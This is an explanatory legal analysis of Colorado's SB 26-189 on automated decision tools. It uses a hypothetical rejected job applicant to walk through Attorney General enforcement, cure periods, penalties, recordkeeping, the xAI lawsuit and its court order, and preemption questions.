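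Supporters of the change reply that existing law is enough and that the old duties were costly and vague. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the repeal to criticism that the duties would stifle innovation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes a move from "vague standards" to "bright-line rules". Before SB 26-189, Senator Baisley proposed a simpler replacement, the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*, which would have declared that discrimination law applies whatever technology a business uses. He later co-sponsored SB 26-189.

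Existing law gives Solis some help in finding evidence. Once she files a charge, the Civil Rights Commission's rules require the employer to keep all candidates' applications and assessments. If the employer destroys them, the Division can presume that they would have hurt the employer's case. Solis can examine the evidence in the investigative file, except for confidential material. The Attorney General can also file a charge, without waiting for a victim to file one, if a practice has a "significant societal or community impact". But someone must first suspect discrimination, and the preserved files won't show candidates' ages if the employer never recorded them.

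The complaint about vagueness is only partly convincing. Courts routinely apply a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, but they have much less experience deciding what counts as reasonable testing for bias. A tool can also pass one test and fail another. For example, it might select older and younger applicants at equal rates but reject qualified older applicants more often than qualified younger ones.

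Cost was a bigger concern for mid-sized firms than for the smallest, because the 2024 Act exempted small deployers from some of its duties. FPF (2026) notes that the new law removed that exemption, along with the presumption in favor of firms that met the old requirements. The old assessments would also have been less useful to Solis than the objection implies. The 2024 Act did not require firms to publish them, so they would have helped her mainly by making the employer look for and correct problems.

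Firms still have some reason to test, because a vendor that has never checked its tool risks a larger share of the fault. In Solis's case, reducing that share from 40% to 20% would save the vendor $20,000. But if a vendor tests its tool and finds an age gap, it has to warn its customers, and a claimant could later use the warning as evidence. A vendor that expects few lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test.

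The legislature could have kept a narrower duty, such as comparing selection rates by age, sex and race once a year. The Denver employer would then have to add a voluntary question to its application form, keep the answers from the recruiter, and do a few hours of arithmetic. The small number of applicants would limit what the employer could learn from one year, but its vendor could combine results from all its customers.

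## Enforcement and legal challenges

Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce SB 26-189, and a federal court order currently prevents that office from doing so. The court issued the order in April 2026 in a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, and the order will almost certainly still apply on 1 January 2027. Employers will therefore have to send notices and explanations to people like Renata Solis for some time before the state can penalize them for failing to do so.

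### Who can enforce the law

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 26-189. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. District attorneys can usually bring cases under that act too, and some injured people can sue for damages, but SB 26-189 allows neither. If the Denver employer never explains its rejection, Solis can only ask the Attorney General to act, because she cannot ask a court to order an explanation.

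The Colorado General Assembly preserved existing remedies, including those under the Consumer Protection Act, so a false statement might still lead to a private lawsuit. For example, if a landlord's notice falsely claims that a person reads every application, a would-be tenant who pays a $50 application fee because of that claim might sue, since the claim would be deceptive even if SB 26-189 did not exist. Suing would be harder for Solis, because private claims under the Consumer Protection Act mainly protect customers, and she was not buying anything.

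### From complaint to cure

Suppose the court order has ended, and the Denver employer posts its pre-use notice but sends none of the 77 disclosures due on 7 April 2027. Solis remembers reading in the notice that a letter would come within 30 days, and files a complaint on the Attorney General's website.

The Department of Law does not have to investigate complaints under the law. In *SB 26-189*, the legislature's estimate of the bill's cost, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) expected the Department to rank these complaints alongside all its other complaints about deceptive trade practices and investigate as its resources allow.

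If the Attorney General takes up the case and considers a cure possible, he or she first issues a notice of violation. The employer has sixty days from receiving the notice to correct the violation. If the notice arrives on 1 June, the deadline is 31 July.

The statute does not define a cure. For missing disclosures, it should mean writing to all 77 people, not just the one who complained. The letters would still be late, but if lateness made the violation incurable, the cure period would be useless for disclosures. An employer that sent the letters on 31 July, 145 days after the rejection, could therefore cure its violation without helping Solis much.

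A missing pre-use notice is harder to cure, because nobody can give applicants advance notice of a decision already made. The Attorney General could accept a notice for future applicants as a cure, or decide that no cure is possible and sue at once.

It is also unclear whether a business can still face legal action after it cures a violation. The version of the bill that Armstrong and Vivek described on 6 May ruled out penalties after a timely cure but still allowed an injunction against future violations. The final text omits both provisions. It allows a lawsuit if the business "fails to cure", which implies that a business that does cure cannot be sued.

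### Knowing and repeated violations

The Attorney General can skip the cure period by demonstrating that a business violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The statute defines neither word.

The 77 missing letters could be 77 violations or the result of one failed email run. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for a rule limiting "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. Some such limit makes sense, because few businesses would get a cure period if every mistake that affected two people counted as repeated. But an employer that never set up a process for sending letters has a systemic problem, even if it has shown up in only one hiring round.

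"Knowingly" could mean that the employer knew it was breaking the law, or only that it knew it was not sending letters. On the first reading, an employer that ignored its lawyer's warning would not get sixty days, but one that never asked whether the law covered its tool would get them, giving a careless employer some reason not to ask.

The notice and cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030, as does a clause that lets courts reduce penalties for violations a business corrects quickly. The act has no transitional rule. An employer that received a notice on 15 December 2029 would have sixty days to cure, until 13 February 2030, but the provision granting that period would expire seventeen days into it.

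### What 77 missing disclosures could cost

The maximum civil penalty is $20,000 per violation. Under the Consumer Protection Act, each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring round as a whole | 1 | $20,000 |
| Each missing disclosure | 77 | $1,540,000 |
| Each missing disclosure, plus a missing pre-use notice for each applicant | 164 | $3,280,000 |

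The second row is the most natural count for the Denver employer, which owed each of the 77 people an explanation. The third row would apply only if the employer had also failed to post its pre-use notice. It could argue that the missing notice was one omission, not 87, because a single public notice would have covered everyone.

For a trucking company with annual revenue of $12 million, $1.54 million is about 13% of revenue. A court can set a much lower penalty, and at $500 for each missing letter, the total would be $38,500. None of it would go to Solis, because civil penalties go to the state.

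The deceptive trade practice that the act adds to the list does not require intent, so an employer could owe a penalty for an honest mistake that it failed to correct in time.

### Records as evidence

The Denver employer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" until at least 8 March 2030, three years after it rejected the applicants. The statute gives version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes as examples, but none of these would prove that the employer had written to Solis. To prove that, it needs a copy of each disclosure and a log of when it sent them. A dated screenshot of the job page would help prove that it posted the pre-use notice.

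In August, Fisher Phillips told employers that the draft rules specified the records they must keep as proof in much more detail than the statute did. The extra detail also helps the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents under the Consumer Protection Act. If an investigator asked only about Solis's letter, a complete log would show that the other 76 letters were missing too.

The duty to keep records applies only to deployers of covered tools, so an employer that thinks its tool is not covered may decide to keep no records. This is risky because, if the Attorney General disagrees, the employer will have to overcome the presumption of material influence without the recruiter's notes or the dated list that could have done so. Failing to keep the records would also be a separate violation.

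### Enforcement without a budget

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a post to write the rules. Armstrong and Vivek projected no spending on the law in the following year, when the Department could bring its first cases. They assumed that businesses would comply and that complaints would add little work.

There may be few complaints, but that would be weak evidence of compliance. Solis knew to complain because the employer had posted a notice. If it had not posted or sent anything, she would have had no reason to think that a program had scored her. Complaints are therefore more likely to expose an employer that follows part of the law than one that ignores it entirely.

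New York City's experience with its hiring-tool law supports this concern. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Colorado's Attorney General could also learn more by checking job pages than by waiting for complaints, but would have to pay for those checks from the existing budget.

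From January 2028, the Attorney General must report to legislators each year how many actions the office filed and completed, how many cure periods it offered, how many businesses failed to meet them, and in how many cases it considered a cure impossible. The report must give separate figures for developers and deployers. It need not include the number of complaints or investigations, so a low number of cases could mean either that the office found few violations or that it investigated little.

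The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and also expires on 1 January 2030. The statute calls for a report "every year thereafter", but there will be only two, in 2028 and 2029, unless the legislature extends the duty. The first may contain little because of the court order.

### The request for a longer runway

In September, Crenshaw asked for either a grace period or a statement that the Attorney General would use discretion at first. After the October letter contained a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", he asked the Department to write it into Rule 1.

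He has good reason to want it in a rule, because Attorney General Philip Weiser, in office since 2019, cannot serve a third consecutive term. His successor will take over in January 2027 and make almost all the enforcement decisions. The letter also does not define "egregious". It adds little for a business that makes an honest mistake before 2030, because the statute already gives the business sixty days to correct the mistake.

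The twelve-month delay that the Chamber preferred could apply only to requirements that the rules add, because the Attorney General cannot postpone duties that the legislature imposed. During the delay, the Denver employer could leave out the score and the reasons for it, but it would still have to send Solis, within thirty days, a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it.

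By 1 January, the statute's text had been available for more than seven months, but the adopted rules had been available for only 43 days, a short time for a firm that needs new software and trained reviewers.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules rather than a delay. EPIC objected at the October hearing that deployers could keep avoiding responsibility, and that objection also counts against a long grace period. Employers that plan to comply would use the time to prepare, but those that have persuaded themselves the law does not cover them would gain another year without scrutiny.

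### What the April court order suspends

The court may instead give the Chamber's members much of their grace period. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, bars the Attorney General from starting enforcement or investigations for alleged violations of the 2024 Act. It also covers any replacement enacted in the 2026 legislative session, including SB 26-189. The order's protection lasts until fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.

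Accounts of the order differ on whom it protects. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that alleged violations in the protected period are safe from penalties and investigation, without limiting this protection to xAI. The order's text supports Bloomberg Government's account because it refers to "alleged violations" without saying who committed them. The state could argue for a narrower reading, since xAI had asked for an injunction only for itself, but an Attorney General who acted on that reading would risk contempt of court.

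In the joint motion that led to the order, the Attorney General said he did not intend to enforce the law until the rulemaking had ended, as quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. That statement alone would have allowed enforcement to begin once the rules were final, but the order also requires enforcement to wait for the court's ruling.

xAI must file its request within 28 days after "final adoption" of the rules. If that means 19 November, when the Attorney General adopted them according to Staney, the deadline is 17 December. If it means 1 January, when they take effect, the deadline is 29 January. The docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* had collected by 16 November included no such request. The order has no end date in case xAI never files, so the state would then have to ask the court to lift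 it.

The order does not postpone anyone's duties, but it permanently bars enforcement against violations that occur during the protected period. Suppose the court rules on 15 March 2027, which would end the period on 29 March. If the Denver employer had posted no pre-use notice before it rejected Solis on 8 March, the Attorney General could never penalize it for that. The Attorney General could still take action over the missing disclosures, because they were not due until 7 April, after the period ended.

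A ruling on 15 April would extend the period to 29 April and shield both failures. The Attorney General might argue that an employer that still had not written to Solis on 30 April was committing a continuing violation. The statute does not resolve this question, and an employer could respond that it broke the law only once, when the thirty days ended.

Discrimination suits can go ahead in the meantime, since the order binds only the Attorney General. The order would also apply to a successor, because federal procedure automatically substitutes a new officeholder in a suit like this.

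### xAI's case after the repeal

xAI sued on 9 April over the 2024 Act, with claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the Act an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) summarizes the argument as an objection to making developers re-engineer a model's outputs to fit viewpoints the state prefers.

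The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. Federal law lets the United States intervene in an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. In its complaint, the department argued that the 2024 Act pressured deployers to adjust their systems until demographic disparities disappeared, and that doing so would itself be discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI also objected that the Act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

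SB 26-189 removed the main provisions that these arguments challenged, including the duty of care and the exemption for diversity programs. Almost nothing challenged on equal protection grounds remains in the law. The court anticipated a change in the law and allowed xAI to amend its complaint when it files its request.

A First Amendment claim could survive in a different form, because the new law compels speech. Vendors must describe their tools' known limitations and harmful uses, and employers must explain their decisions. Courts usually give states considerable room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own product, such as a statement that a tool misreads two-column résumés. A vendor would have a stronger objection if the state required it to describe its product as biased while the vendor disputed the evidence.

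The due process claim could target vague terms such as "non-de minimis" and "commercially reasonable". The rules give those terms more definite meanings, which helps the state unless a court strikes the rules down. xAI could argue under the Commerce Clause that the law might apply to a worker in Ohio whose employer also does business in Colorado, but that is a weak ground for blocking the law's application to a job in Denver.

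xAI may also struggle to show that the new law affects it. If Grok qualifies for the exclusion for general-purpose chatbots, xAI owes no documents to anyone. If xAI sells Grok for screening job applicants or borrowers, it has a real stake in the case, but the documents it would have to provide are much less burdensome than the duties it sued over.

### Federal preemption

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes the Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado lawsuit as part of a wider federal campaign. That campaign includes President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a March 2026 national legislative framework for AI. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the Colorado case was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law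 under the executive order.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. To override one, the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress. Jenner & Block noted after the intervention that attempts to get preemption through Congress had so far failed. A future federal statute could still override all or part of SB 26-189, depending on its wording. A statute preempting state rules on how companies build AI models, for example, might leave Colorado's disclosure duties in place.

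Lenders have a more conventional argument that needs no new legislation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already bars states from regulating certain subjects it covers, including the duties of a business that refuses someone because of a credit report. A lender could argue that the Act displaces Colorado's disclosure requirement when a program's score was based on such a report. The state could reply that using the program triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not a credit report was involved. Even if the lender won, the argument would not help the Denver employer, which used only résumés.

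### Authority for the rules

A business could also challenge the Attorney General's rules under state law. The rules on adverse-outcome disclosures and consumer rights have a secure legal basis, because the clauses ordering them took effect on passage. The general rulemaking power in section 6-1-1706(5) does not take effect until 1 January 2027, apparently because a numbering error put subsection (6) into force on passage instead.

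The rules on material influence and on developers' documents need that general power or a substitute for it. The Colorado Department of Law's formal statement of its authority, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), cites subsection (5) but does not address when that subsection takes effect. It is unclear whether anyone has formally objected.

The same statement cites, as a substitute, the 2024 Act's power to make rules for "implementing and enforcing part 17" of the Consumer Protection Act. That power remains in force until the repeal takes effect on 1 January. A challenger would argue that "part 17" meant the 2024 Act when the Attorney General adopted the rules, so the old power could not support rules for that Act's replacement. The Department could answer that "part 17" refers to a location in the statute book and therefore covers whatever law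 the legislature puts there.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law (2026) also relies on section 6-1-108(1), which allows rules needed to administer the Consumer Protection Act. This may be the state's best argument, because that power was in force throughout and SB 26-189 is part of the same act. The rules are also not binding until 1 January, when subsection (5) takes effect. A court would have little reason to defeat the legislature's evident plan over one wrong digit, though judges sometimes apply a statute as written despite such errors.

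A successful challenge would probably have a limited effect. The draft includes a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the remaining rules if a court strikes one down. Without the presumption of material influence, the Attorney General would have to prove under the statute alone that the Denver program's score affected Solis's rejection. That would be easy in her case, because the recruiter never opened her file, but much harder if the recruiter had read it alongside the score. The Attorney General could restore the presumption by readopting it under subsection (5) after 1 January, following another round of public notice, comments and a hearing.
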